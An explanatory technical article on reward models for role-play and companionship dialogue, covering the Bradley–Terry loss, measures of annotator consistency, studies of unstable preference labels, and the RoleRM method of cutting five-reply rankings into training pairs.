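# Annotation consistency and continuous versus discrete preference labels in reward models for subjective dialogue

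## How human judgments of dialogue become a reward score

A language model that plays a character, keeps someone company or tells a story with a user gets much of its manner from human opinion. Its developers first train it to predict text. They then show people alternative replies, record which ones people prefer, and use those records to train the model to produce more replies of that kind. This second stage is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

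A reward model gives each of the dialogue model's responses a score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. Developers need one because reinforcement learning produces far more new replies than any team of annotators could read. Training shifts the dialogue model towards replies that score well. Developers can also generate several replies to the same message and send only the highest-scoring one.

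A program can often check whether a sum or a piece of code is right. Role-play and companionship have no such check, so human judgments are nearly all the evidence of quality, and their errors pass into the reward score. Another person, or the same person a week later, may judge the same two replies differently. There is also the question of whether a label should record only which reply was preferred or also by how much. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, credit their role-play reward model's results to consistent annotation and to what they call "continuous" preferences. The term "continuous" can apply to several different stages between a person's impression and a trained score.

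### Two replies and no answer key

Suppose a character profile describes Radek, a night-shift pharmacist in a small town. He is curt with strangers and does not like people to know that he failed the medical entrance exam twice. The user, playing a customer, says that Radek knows a lot about medicine and asks why he never became a doctor. In reply A, Radek slides the paper bag across the counter and says that the shop closes in ten minutes. In reply B, he stops counting tablets, admits that he sat the exam twice, and asks the customer to keep it to herself.

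Reply A fits Radek's profile. Reply B gives the user something to respond to and moves the story on, but is somewhat out of character, because Radek tells a stranger the thing he hides. A written guideline does not fully settle the choice. Ding and colleagues told their annotators to fault replies that halt further conversation, which counts against A, and replies that violate the character setting without a reason in the context, which counts against B. They also asked for replies that advance the plot and replies that reveal personality in keeping with the profile, but left annotators to weigh these criteria by overall impression.

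Subjective dialogue has clear failures as well as close comparisons. If a third reply had Radek forget that he works in a pharmacy, almost everyone would rank it last, and the same instructions list role confusion as one sign of a worst response. A reward model has to learn from both kinds of case, but a label that records only the winner doesn't distinguish them.

### From a preference pair to a loss

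If an annotator prefers B, the result is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same context and a label marking the preferred one. The context, written $x$, includes the profile and the conversation so far. The preferred response is $y_w$ and the other is $y_l$.

The reward model usually starts life as an ordinary language model. Developers remove the part that predicts the next word and attach a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number, $r(x, y)$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents this design, together with the training rule below, as the standard one. The model scores each response separately. The difference between the two scores is the reward gap:

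$$d = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

A rule called the Bradley–Terry model then converts the gap into a probability that a person prefers $y_w$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 0.5, meaning the two replies are equally likely to be preferred. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities, and a score of 1.3 means nothing on its own.

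According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In its original use, each player has a strength, and the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two players' strengths. In reward modelling, responses take the place of players.

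Training needs a measure of how badly the model predicted the label. The standard choice is the negative log-likelihood, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the annotator actually chose:

$$L = -\log \sigma(d)$$

If the reward model scores Radek's confession at 1.3 and his brush-off at 0.8, the gap is 0.5 and the predicted probability that a person prefers the confession is 0.62. If the annotator chose the confession, the loss is 0.47. If the annotator chose the brush-off, the gap is −0.5, the predicted probability of that choice is 0.38, and the loss is 0.97.

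Training lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each of the model's internal weights, sets the direction and size of a step. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write it for one pair as

$$\nabla L = (\sigma(d) - 1)\,\nabla\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The first factor is the prediction error. Each step moves against the gradient, so it raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, and it does so more strongly the more the label surprised the model:

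| Reward gap | Predicted probability | Loss | Size of the prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

A mistaken label on an easy pair therefore has a large effect on training. If the model correctly scores one reply 2 points above the other and a careless annotator marks the better reply as the loser, the error is 0.88, compared with 0.12 for a correct label.

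The second factor depends on how differently the model represents the two responses. Xie and colleagues show that, in the final scoring layer, the size of the gradient is exactly the prediction error times the distance between the two internal representations. If the model represents two replies almost identically, the correction is weak even when it ranks them wrongly. This could matter for role-play, where both candidates may come from the same dialogue model playing the same character.

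### The continuous scale behind a binary label

The labels in this procedure are binary, but the Bradley–Terry model places every response on a continuous scale of quality. It treats each label as one noisy draw, and the distance between two responses on the scale determines the odds that an annotator prefers one to the other.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, set out assumptions under which the Bradley–Terry formula holds. They assume that each response has a fixed, real-valued utility given its prompt, and that an annotator drawn at random from some population sees each utility shifted by a personal bias and chooses whichever response looks better. If the difference between the annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. If it follows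 a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the result is Thurstone's model, a slightly different formula that Hamilton and colleagues say usually fits data about equally well.

Many binary labels together can carry graded information, even when no annotator reports how strong their preference is. Suppose 100 people compare Radek's two replies and 62 prefer the confession. Training on all 100 labels pushes the gap between the replies' scores up 62 times and down 38 times. These pushes balance when the predicted probability is 0.62, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.49.

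When a pair has only one label, its loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, so the pair alone does not hold the gap at 0.49. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with chatbot arenas, public sites where visitors vote between models. One arena compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. A response in a reward-model dataset is typically compared with just one other response, once. The averaging then has to happen across different pairs. The same weights score every response, so a label on Radek also changes the scores of other guarded characters who open up. Whether this recovers sensible gaps depends on how much the pairs have in common and how noisy the labels are.

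The assumption that disagreement is noise is questionable for matters of taste. A 62 per cent share could come from 62 people who consistently prefer confessions and 38 who consistently prefer reticence, or from 100 people who each waver. Bradley–Terry assigns both groups the same score gap. But asking each person again would help only with the wavering, and a single scale of quality fitted to the divided group would describe none of its members.

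A shared scale also implies that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If reply B scores 0.5 above reply A, and reply C scores 0.5 above B, then C scores 1.0 above A and must be preferred to it 73 per cent of the time. Human preferences may not follow this pattern. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, on preference data, notes that preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the choice is complex, and have many dimensions that the reward model reduces to one number. An annotator might choose A over B for fidelity, B over C for plot, and C over A for charm, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

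How much the exact distances between scores matter depends on what the scores are used for. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, because any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the same response ranked first. That is plainly correct for picking the best of several replies. It is less clearly correct for reinforcement learning that penalises the dialogue model for drifting from its starting point. In that case, a larger gap in score justifies more drift, so stretching part of the scale can change the model that training produces.

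The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the human-preferred response higher. Random guessing gets 50 per cent. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts the same as a gap of 5. High accuracy therefore does not show that the sizes of the gaps mean anything.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the dialogue model directly on preference pairs, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses the same logistic loss to make the preferred response more probable relative to the other, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. The pairs may come from people or from a reward model's scores of several candidates. In the second case, the reward model's errors still reach the dialogue model.

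### Where a pipeline is continuous and where it is discrete

The terms "continuous" and "discrete" can describe the question annotators answer, the number used in the loss, or the trained model's output. The choice for one doesn't determine the choice for the others.

The response format determines what an annotator can express. The coarsest format is a plain choice between A and B, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that also allows a tie. A strength scale offers ordered categories such as "slightly better" and "much better". A slider lets the annotator mark any point between the two replies. A ranking of several replies gives more information than a single choice, but it is still discrete, since it records the order of the replies and not how close they were.

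The loss above takes a hard label as its training target, a 0 or 1 for which response won. Developers can instead supply a soft label, such as 0.62 for the share of annotators who chose the confession, or add a margin, an amount by which the loss requires the preferred response to outscore the other. The reason, according to *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), is that a reward model should capture the relative distance between two responses as well as tell them apart.

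A Bradley–Terry reward model outputs one score on a continuous scale, whatever labels it learned from. Other designs output a distribution over possible ratings. Generative reward models produce their verdict as text, such as the digit 4, so their output is discrete. *Think, then Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for video, points out that ordinary next-word training treats these digits as unrelated words, so it penalises a 4 in place of a 5 about as heavily as a 1 in place of a 5.

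A developer could collect slider positions and then keep only which side of the middle each one fell on. The annotator's answer would be continuous, the label in the loss discrete, and the score continuous again. Ding and colleagues obtain their Continuous Implicit Preferences differently. Annotators rank five replies by overall impression, the researchers split each ranking into pairs, and the standard Bradley–Terry loss receives a hard label for each pair. The model learns a continuous scale, as any Bradley–Terry reward model does, but annotators never state a degree of preference, and the loss uses only the hard labels.

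## How consistently people judge dialogue

Ding and colleagues credit their reward model's results partly to consistent annotation. Consistency can mean that annotators agree with one another, that each annotator agrees with their own earlier choices, or that one person's choices fit a single ranking. Labels can have one of these properties without the others, so a claim of consistency means little unless we know which one was measured.

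### What the measures can detect

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same judgment. If two people compare the same 100 pairs of replies and pick the same reply in 70 of them, their raw agreement is 70 per cent. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people tossing coins would match on about 50. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

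where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With balanced two-way choices $p_e$ is 0.5, so 70 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.4.

The chance level depends on how evenly people use the options. Suppose two annotators mark single replies as in or out of character, and each marks 80 per cent of them as in character. They would agree on 68 per cent of replies by chance, so the same 70 per cent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.06. Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid this problem if developers shuffle which reply appears on the left.

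Kappa doesn't measure whether annotators are right. Two people who always pick the longer reply have a kappa of 1. It also doesn't show why people differ, though asking the same person twice helps explain that.

Test–retest agreement is how often a person repeats their own judgment on the same item later. In both the divided group and the wavering group described earlier, 62 per cent choose Radek's confession, and two people picked at random agree about 53 per cent of the time. Test–retest agreement is 100 per cent in the divided group but only about 53 per cent in the wavering group, if everyone there wavers with the same odds.

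The same reasoning applies to real groups, which are mixtures. As long as people answer afresh each time, their average agreement with each other can't exceed their average agreement with themselves on a retest. The difference between the two figures reflects how much stable tastes vary. A dataset with 68 per cent on both measures would give no sign of lasting differences in taste. If agreement between people were 68 per cent but retest agreement were 95 per cent, most of the disagreement would come from those differences.

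Retesting also has limitations. People who remember their first answer tend to repeat it, which inflates measured consistency. An annotator who misreads the guideline the same way every time gets a perfect score.

Developers can also look for cycles in one person's choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Someone answering these three comparisons at random produces a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Cycles can expose a problem that retesting misses, because an annotator who weighs fidelity in one comparison and charm in another may repeat the same cycle every week. The check misses an annotator who always picks the longest reply, since that rule never produces a cycle. It also works only when people judge each pair separately. Ding and colleagues asked annotators to rank five replies, and the ten pairwise preferences implied by a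 single ranking can't contain a cycle.

### Agreement with other people and with oneself

Annotators of early preference datasets agreed only modestly. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024), which builds a reward model from several specialised ones, cites work from 2019 to 2023 and reports that agreement was usually 60 to 75 per cent. On balanced two-way choices, that is a kappa between 0.2 and 0.5. Quan's own dataset has 21,680 samples, almost all in Chinese, of which 4,150 are role-play. Pairs of annotators working from written guides agreed 74 per cent of the time on average. That average also covers factual questions, so agreement on role-play alone could well be lower.

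Agreement in this range doesn't imply at least 25 per cent noise in the labels, although Quan infers that it does. Suppose that every pair has one better reply and that each annotator independently picks the worse one with probability $e$. Two annotators then disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, which reaches 25 per cent when $e$ is about 15 per cent. If mistakes cluster on hard pairs, the average error rate can be higher for the same agreement. It reaches 25 per cent when annotators choose at random on half the pairs and all pick the better reply on the rest. So on these assumptions, 25 per cent is the most noise that 75 per cent agreement allows. Mistakes that annotators share could raise the true figure without lowering agreement. The idea of an error rate doesn't apply to pairs whose replies simply appeal to different people.

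A small test–retest study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) separates changes within a person from differences between people. In the full study, 87 participants made about 1,000 judgments comparing answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair came from a model with access to notes about the participant's life and tastes, and the other from the same model without them. Participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 stored pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

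| First judgment | Same side three days later | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The intervals are calculated from the counts and treat the 75 comparisons as independent. Only ten people made those comparisons, so the real uncertainty is greater.

All the participants were judging for themselves, so differences of taste between people can't explain the 32 per cent that changed. Near-identical answers probably don't explain it either, because the researchers used a language model to select pairs with substantial differences. Some of the changes may be reasonable, since a person can want something different from the same query three days later. Consistency was also a little harder to achieve than in a two-way choice, because a move from "A much better"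 to "about the same" counted as a change, and about 18 per cent of judgments in the main dataset were ties. Someone answering at random in those proportions would choose the same side again about 41 per cent of the time.

Choices were less stable when the first preference was slight, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, since a small gap in quality means odds close to even. But 75 comparisons are too few to establish the difference. If slight and strong preferences were equally stable, a difference at least this large would still appear about one time in six. It may be more surprising that 26 per cent of "much better" choices had changed three days later. The measure also ignores changes of strength, so it can't show whether someone who said "much better" would say "much" again, which matters for anyone who wants to use strength labels as training targets.

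The study used queries to an assistant, which had no character to maintain. Role-play annotators judge a scene on someone else's behalf. The study can't show whether this makes their choices less stable, because they have less at stake, or more stable, because they have a guideline to follow.

### Repeated greetings and reworded prompts

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotations collected for RLHF don't record a preference at all. They looked for annotators who had scored similar items more than once, using two of the few preference datasets with such repeats. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful a prompt is. They counted two scores as inconsistent if the difference was at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts within an annotator's scores.

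In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20 per cent) met that threshold, as did 240 of 673 (36 per cent) in PluriHarms. Neither figure is a clean test–retest rate, because the researchers matched items by an automatic measure of prompt similarity. Only 44 of the 136 PRISM cases were exact repeats of prompt, reply and model. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs the prompts differ in meaning and one deserves a higher harm score, so a gap of 15 points there may be correct.

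The PRISM summary statistics are also hard to reconcile. The reported mean difference over all 683 pairs is 23.7 points. Pairs below the threshold can contribute at most about 12 points to that mean, so the 136 pairs above it would have to differ by almost 59 points on average. Yet the 44 exact repeats among those 136 differ by only 35 points on average. One of these figures may describe a different set of pairs.

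The three PluriHarms pairs that do mean the same thing are better evidence. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 per cent of 281 comparisons, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5 per cent, and further apart in 16.7 per cent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Wording evidently changes some people's harm scores a great deal, though three pairs of prompts are too few to show how common this is.

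Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the 44 exact repeats in PRISM by probable cause:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real opinion to report | 25 (57%) | The same reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: an opinion formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: a failure of the rating process | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
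| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

These percentages support only limited conclusions. The 44 cases entered the analysis because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so the table doesn't show how often people contradict themselves on exact repeats. A single annotator's three scores for a greeting could supply several of the cases, and even if all 44 were independent, the 57 per cent would have an interval from about 42 to 70. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but they separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences by whether the content gives any basis for an opinion, so the finding largely restates the definition. The 44 cases do establish that some people give wildly different scores to identical text, but they don't show what share of RLHF labels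 is empty.

The paper also argues that inconsistency isn't random. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. If inconsistency were noise around a shared opinion, the two halves should have had about the same average. But the scale's upper limit could also explain the difference. An annotator who scores nearly every dangerous prompt close to 100 has no room for a 15-point gap, so they would appear consistent even if they were no more careful than anyone else.

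Both datasets also use absolute scores, which can change while the ranking of replies stays the same. A person who scores Radek's two replies 60 and 75 on Monday and 80 and 95 on Thursday has raised both scores by 20 points but still prefers the same reply. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences, and that people probably have stable preferences where one output is clearly better. They list emotional support among the cases where stability is doubtful, and much companionship dialogue would fall into that group.

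### Four reasons for a changed answer

A slip is a judgment that the annotator would withdraw on seeing it again, typically because they clicked the wrong side, skimmed the character profile, or missed that the reply only repeated the prompt. Slips are the simplest kind of noise, and a majority vote with a few extra labels on the same item will usually correct them. Inattention may explain some of the PRISM cases, although Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

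Judgments made up on the spot are different, because the annotator may be paying full attention. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to survey research in the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. Later psychologists argued that people often assemble a preference from whatever the question brings to mind. An annotator who has just read several replies that ended a scene abruptly may favour Radek's confession because it keeps the conversation going. After reading several replies in which characters spill their secrets to strangers, the same annotator may favour the brush-off. Both choices rest on real considerations, and if the annotator picks the confession 75 per cent of the time, a weak preference for it is a fair label. The label is wrong if the annotator never had a preference, or if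 the choice depends on something a reward model shouldn't learn, such as which reply came first.

People use rating scales differently, which affects scores more than choices. One person may reserve 90 for a reply good enough for a published novel, while another gives 90 to anything without a mistake. The two can rank every reply identically and still disagree on almost every number. Rankings and pairwise choices remove these differences from the data. Strength categories remove only some of them, since one annotator's "slightly better" can be another's "much better".

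Stable differences of taste are the source of disagreement that more careful annotation won't remove. For example, some readers want a guarded character to stay guarded, and others don't. These differences are easy to confuse with different readings of the guideline. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which annotators may take to mean informative, emotionally supportive, or easy to act on. Annotators with any of these readings would give consistent answers if retested. A developer might train separate reward models for groups of users who want different things from a reply, but should rewrite the guideline if annotators only read a word differently. Neither consistency checks nor majority voting can distinguish the two cases, and majority voting also treats a minority taste as a mistake. To distinguish them, someone has to interview the annotators or compare their answers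 across many related items.

How much people disagree also depends on what they are comparing. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) propose that people disagree when a prompt has several valid answers and when two replies are near-paraphrases. Three annotators sorted 150 examples from six datasets and judged that 106 allowed more than one correct answer and 26 had two replies with no useful difference between them. An existing reward model's scores correlated with estimated popular preference at 0.57 where several answers were valid and 0.80 where only one was. Near-paraphrases barely changed the correlation (0.63 against 0.64), although there were only 26 of them. Nearly every role-play prompt has several valid answers, so this sorting would put role-play among the harder cases.

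*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a paper that trains reward models partly on role-play data, distinguishes annotation error from annotation disagreement. Its data record which reply in a pair was better and also label each reply as good, normal or bad. An error occurs when the two contradict each other, such as when the preferred reply is labelled normal and the rejected one good. The researchers removed these errors, which made up less than 0.1 per cent of the data. In a disagreement, annotators agree on which reply is better but differ on how much better it is. For example, two annotators may both label the preferred reply good, while one labels the rejected reply normal and the other labels it bad.

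The distinction between error and disagreement is sensible, because discarding a contradiction differs from discarding an honest difference about degree, but it omits the case that causes most trouble in subjective dialogue. If one annotator prefers Radek's confession and another prefers his brush-off, there is no error by the paper's definitions, since neither has contradicted themselves, and no disagreement, since they don't rank the two replies in the same order. The 0.1 per cent figure therefore measures whether the labels on one pair are consistent with each other, and can't show how often a second annotator would reverse the choice.

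Six experts labeled the role-play replies in that paper, and the researchers accepted a label only if at least two experts agreed on it. The strictness of this rule depends on how many experts judged each reply. When four or more people choose from three labels, at least two must match, so the rule can reject labels only when two or three experts judge a reply.

### Changing the task

Developers can raise agreement by changing what they ask annotators. Higher agreement is worth much less if the new task merely steered everyone towards the same answer than if it helped people notice things they used to miss. An experiment that measures only agreement therefore can't show that people judged better. Ghafouri and colleagues list several marks of a genuine preference, including stability over time, stability under rewording, and power to predict what people choose. Of these three, only the last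 compares a judgment with something outside the annotation task.

Quan tested whether people agree more when they break a judgment into parts. The experiment randomly split 200 pairs of responses, taken from text creation rather than role-play, into two groups. For one group, three annotators ranked each pair directly. For the other, the annotators scored five qualities (intent conformity, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic) before giving an overall preference. Agreement was higher on the separate qualities than on the direct rankings, and scoring the qualities first also raised agreement on the overall preference. If each group had about 100 pairs, a difference of less than roughly nine percentage points in overall agreement could be due to chance.

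The result is plausible, since a checklist makes annotators less likely to miss a flaw in logic when the prose is charming. But the checklist also gives every annotator the same five considerations in the same order, which would increase agreement even if the list left out what readers most enjoy. Quan had no outside standard to check either group's judgments against, so the experiment shows only that people judged more alike.

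Ding and colleagues disagree. They argue that defining separate dimensions and scoring them adds noise in subjective domains, so their annotators ranked replies by overall impression. They offer this as a premise and don't compare the two methods. Quan's experiment is some evidence against them, though agreement on whether a text is logical may not carry over to agreement on whether Radek is being himself. The two methods are also more similar than they look, because the RoleRM guideline lists criteria for the best and worst replies, and annotators decide only how to weight them.

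Padmakumar and colleagues changed the question, asking annotators to imagine ten people and estimate how many would prefer each answer. This lets a person who prefers A report that most others would prefer B. The researchers say this gives more reliable results than asking for direct votes, but the paper's main text does not compare the two. The estimates could converge only because annotators share the same idea of popular taste. Of the changes described here, this would be the easiest to check properly, by collecting real votes on the same pairs and comparing them with the estimated shares.

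Asking people to both rate and rank the same items tests whether their preferences depend on the form of the question. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) measures this with a score called feedback consistency. It converts the ratings of two responses into a preference for response 1, response 2 or a tie. The pair scores 1 if this matches the ranking collected for it, and 0 otherwise.

A mismatch can reflect a coarse rating scale or a real reversal. If an annotator rates Radek's replies equally but prefers the confession when forced to choose, the scale was probably too coarse to register a slight preference. If the annotator rates the brush-off higher but still prefers the confession, the preference has reversed. Ghafouri and colleagues note that psychologists documented such reversals in 1971, in people who chose one option but put a higher number on the other. Someone rating a single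 reply compares it with a remembered standard, while someone choosing between two replies notices their differences. A match shows only that both forms of the question lead to the same answer, not that the answer is good, and a reversal doesn't show which form to trust.

The largest change in human disagreement in the RoleRM work came from editing the replies. In the RoleRMBench test set, the replies meant to be better came from human-written dialogue in novels, films and television, and language models wrote many of the worse ones. Ding and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek, to rephrase the human-written lines so that both replies in a pair had a similar surface style. This lowered what they call the human disagreement rate from 14.2 per cent to 2.8 per cent.

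The rate's name is slightly misleading, because the rate seems to count departures from the intended answer and may not measure disagreement between annotators at all. The paper explains that annotators had sometimes misjudged which reply was the positive one, because the human-written lines could look less polished or more dense with narrative. The paper does not report how many pairs the two percentages are based on.

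Ding and colleagues conclude that the paraphrasing removed a distraction and left the real difference in quality visible. If they are right, people did judge better, and the intended answer provides the outside standard that Quan's experiment lacked. But that standard depends on the assumption that the human-written line is the better reply. Some annotators may have preferred the polished version because they liked polish, and users might like it too. DeepSeek may also have improved the lines it rewrote. It had the highest average of the 13 models that Ding and colleagues compared for role-play writing, where another language model, GPT-4o, was the judge. The fall does show that surface style had been affecting a noticeable share of judgments, and that people find the intended answer more often once style no longer varies.

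This result concerns the benchmark. Ding and colleagues report no agreement rate or repeat judgments for the rankings used to train RoleRM, which cover about 35,000 conversations. They acknowledge that ranking all five candidates was hard even for experienced annotators. Several experts rechecked the uncertain cases together, confirmed only the best and worst reply in each group, and dropped the cases they couldn't decide.

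## Cutting a ranking into training pairs

The Bradley–Terry loss compares two replies at a time, so a ranking of five has to be split into pairs before it can be used to train a reward model. Ding and colleagues tried three ways of making pairs from their role-play rankings, and with one of them the model failed to train properly. Their explanation is partly right, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

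### From five replies to one order

Ding and colleagues took some of their conversations from published role-play datasets and generated others with proprietary models that played the user and the character. They produced five candidate replies for each turn. Annotators read the character profile, the conversation, the user's latest message and the candidates, in that order. They picked the best and worst replies first, then ranked the other three by comparing them in pairs and weighing overall quality.

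Annotators were instructed not to treat length as a sign of quality and to mark down wordy replies, typically those over about 80 words. If all five replies were mediocre, they were to rank first the one that did most to keep the conversation going. The paper mentions "tie handling" among its ranking criteria, but the guideline describes no way to record a tie, so two equally good replies presumably still got different places.

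The annotation covered about 35,000 multi-turn sessions, and the pair counts below suggest one ranking per session. A ranking doesn't record how much better one reply is than the next. A fifth-place reply in which Radek forgets that he works in a pharmacy could be slightly worse than the fourth or much worse, and the ranking would be the same.

### What "continuous" refers to

Ding and colleagues argue that preferences in role-play lie on a continuous spectrum from 0 to 1, and that methods which pick out only the best and worst of several responses reduce them to a binary choice. In their alternative, Continuous Implicit Preferences (CIP), annotators mentally add and subtract points for each response but report only the resulting order, so they don't have to put numbers on their impressions. The preferences are "implicit" because annotators don't report how strong they are.

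It doesn't enter the loss either, because all three versions of the training data use hard labels with the standard Bradley–Terry loss. Ding and colleagues say on their project page that they follow the "classic" reward-model training method in OpenRLHF, an open-source training library.

| Stage | What it contains | Continuous? |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's impression | An unrecorded sense of how good each reply is | Perhaps |
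| Ranking | One of 120 possible orders | No |
| Training pair | A winner and a loser | No |
| Reward score | A real number for each reply | Yes |

The two continuous stages are also present when annotators choose between two replies, so they don't distinguish RoleRM from an ordinary reward model. A ranking adds each reply's position relative to the others. If the researchers use every pair, the top reply wins four comparisons, the second wins three, and so on down to none. These win counts are a kind of graded signal, but they always fall in equal steps, even if the annotator thought the gaps between replies were unequal.

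CIP's pairs are also defined as "agreement-based". But the researchers compared the three methods using the rankings as first collected, and applied majority voting and expert checks only in later versions. The comparison therefore tests ways of cutting up rankings, but not the agreement that is supposed to be half of the method.

### Three ways to cut the same ranking

Suppose an annotator ranks five replies A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst. The three methods produce these pairs, with the winner first:

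| Method | Pairs | Per ranking | From 35,000 rankings | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent (NEB) | AB, BC, CD, DE | 4 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| Best/worst (BW) | AB, AC, AD, AE, BE, CE, DE | 7 | 245,000 | 220,000 |
| All (FULL) | The seven above, plus BC, BD, CD | 10 | 350,000 | 290,000 |

The adjacent count matches exactly, but the best/worst set is about 25,000 pairs short and the full set about 60,000 short. The paper doesn't explain why. Dropped ties are an unlikely cause, because tied replies sit next to each other in a ranking, so dropping them should have noticeably cut the adjacent count too. All the counts are rounded, but rounding can't account for a gap of 17 per cent.

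Adjacent pairs imply the whole ranking. If A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat E, the other six results follow. The seven best/worst pairs leave the order of B, C and D open. If only the amount of ranking information mattered, adjacent pairs should do better than best/worst pairs.

Ding and colleagues found the opposite when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta, on each set with identical hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size). Training on adjacent pairs did not converge reliably. With best/worst pairs, performance rose early and then oscillated. With all pairs, it rose steadily for two epochs, or passes through the data, and fell slightly in the third. The paper's training settings list only two epochs, so the third must come from a setup not described there.

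The evidence is a set of training curves. The text gives no accuracies for the three versions and reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, which would show how much of the oscillation is due to chance. It is reasonable to accept that adjacent pairs did clearly worse, though the paper doesn't report by how much. For the other two methods, the difference between "oscillated" and "slipped a little" is weak evidence for preferring either one.

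### Are the gradients weak?

Ding and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss receiving gradients only from "narrowly separated response pairs", which they say produces weak and inconsistent updates. But a single close pair produces a large gradient, because the prediction error shrinks as the winner's lead grows.

What shrinks is the average over many labels. Suppose a share $p$ of judgments favour the better reply, and let $d$ be its score minus the other's. A label for the better reply contributes $\sigma(d) - 1$ to the gradient, which widens the gap, and a label for the other contributes $\sigma(d)$, which narrows it. The expected gradient is

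$$p(\sigma(d) - 1) + (1 - p)\,\sigma(d) = \sigma(d) - p$$

When the two scores are equal, every label pushes with strength 0.5. If $p$ is 0.6, 60 labels in 100 push one way and 40 push the other, for an average of 0.10. If $p$ is 0.95, the average is 0.45. The close pair's labels are also noisier, so it takes roughly a hundred times as many to establish its direction with the same confidence. Its updates are therefore better described as inconsistent than weak. The small expected gradient is partly appropriate, since a close pair needs only a small gap in score.

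To see how this plays out across a ranking, give the five replies latent qualities of 2, 1, 0.5, 0 and −1:

| Gap in quality | Pairs | Probability that the better reply wins | Expected gradient at equal scores (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | BC, CD | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 1 | AB, BD, DE | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | AC, CE | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 2 | AD, BE | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 3 | AE | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The four true neighbours all fall in the top two rows. But annotators don't know the true order, so which pairs are adjacent in the data will vary. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, accounts for this. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best of five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on, with better replies more likely to be picked each time. With these qualities, an annotator would produce the correct order A, B, C, D, E only 11 per cent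 of the time. Summing over all 120 orders gives the wrong winner in 33 per cent of adjacent pairs, 18 per cent of best/worst pairs and 22 per cent of all pairs. The average push in the right direction, again starting from equal scores, is 0.17 per adjacent pair, 0.32 per best/worst pair and 0.28 per pair across all pairs.

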